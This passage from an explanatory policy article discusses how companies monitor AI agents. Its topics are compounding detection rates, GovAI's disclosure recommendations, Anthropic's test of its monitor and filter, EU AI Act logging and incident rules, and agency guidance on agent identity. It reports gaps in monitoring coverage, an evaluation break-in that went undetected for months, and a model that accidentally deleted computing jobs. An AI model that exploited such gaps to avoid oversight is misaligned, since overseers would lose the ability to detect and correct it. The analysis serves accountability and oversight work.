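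A harmful run has to get through several stages before anyone acts on it. Suppose the company monitors 90% of runs, the monitor flags 90% of attacks in them, the filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see. Although every rate is at least 80%, the company catches only 58% of attacks. An outsider who knows only the monitor's flag rate can't work out that overall rate.

GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish five things:

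1. the share of model output they monitor, for each type of use
2. the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
3. the share of those that the reviewer escalates
4. the time between an attack and its detection
5. evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble what a real one would look like

Strictly speaking, the fifth is a recommendation to make the attacks realistic, but outsiders would need some evidence that they are realistic to trust the second and third figures.

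The criticism of Anthropic is largely fair, but the *Alignment Risk Update* does report a small test of the filter. The company hid five attacks in a day of real traffic, and four reached the final stage. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. There was no such test for the monitor that reads only the model's output. Anthropic also reported that two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many computing jobs set off the monitor but did not get through the filter.

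Anthropic publishes its coverage by type of traffic, which meets most of the first recommendation. It withholds details of known weaknesses so that future models do not learn about them from search results or training data. This is a good reason not to describe the best attack, but it hardly applies to a detection rate or a time lag.

The time lag before detection may be the most useful missing figure. The Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that one break-in during an evaluation in April 2026 went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The monitoring of internal agents mostly did not cover such evaluations, so the delay is better evidence of how long a gap in coverage can last than of how well the monitors work.

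### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging and monitoring that apply mainly to *high-risk* systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or serves as a safety component in certain products. An office agent that pays invoices and answers mail would normally not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the manager also had it rank job applications.

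A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. Each must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Claude Code's 30-day default would probably be too short. The deployer must also assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and tell the provider immediately about a serious incident.

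Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause until it has informed the authorities. A provider that wipes and restarts an agent straight after an incident could break this rule.

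Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In December 2026, therefore, no company yet has to keep an agent's logs under the high-risk rules, although data-protection, financial or employment law may require records.

Under Article 111, the high-risk rules will cover a system already in use on those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment agent that a private company starts in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required logs. It is unclear what counts as a significant change for an agent that rewrites its own notes every day. A new underlying model might well count, but a new note probably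 would not.

Under separate rules, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. These rules apply to the model's developer, so they do not require the office company to monitor its agent.

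### Official guidance

Government guidance is closer to the launch conditions above, but it isn't binding. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, recommends giving each agent its own verified identity and short-lived credentials. It also advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and have a person approve actions with serious consequences.

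With a separate identity, the bank's log would show whether the manager or the agent had made a payment. The register also becomes easier to check, because each account belongs to one agent. But an identity shows only which agent is acting, and an agent with a valid identity can still be following instructions from a stranger's email.

NIST's cybersecurity centre is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The centre asked for comments on how to identify an agent, limit its permissions and link its actions to the person responsible. A company setting up an agent now can follow the general advice, but must decide for itself how long a lease should last and what happens when the monitor fails.
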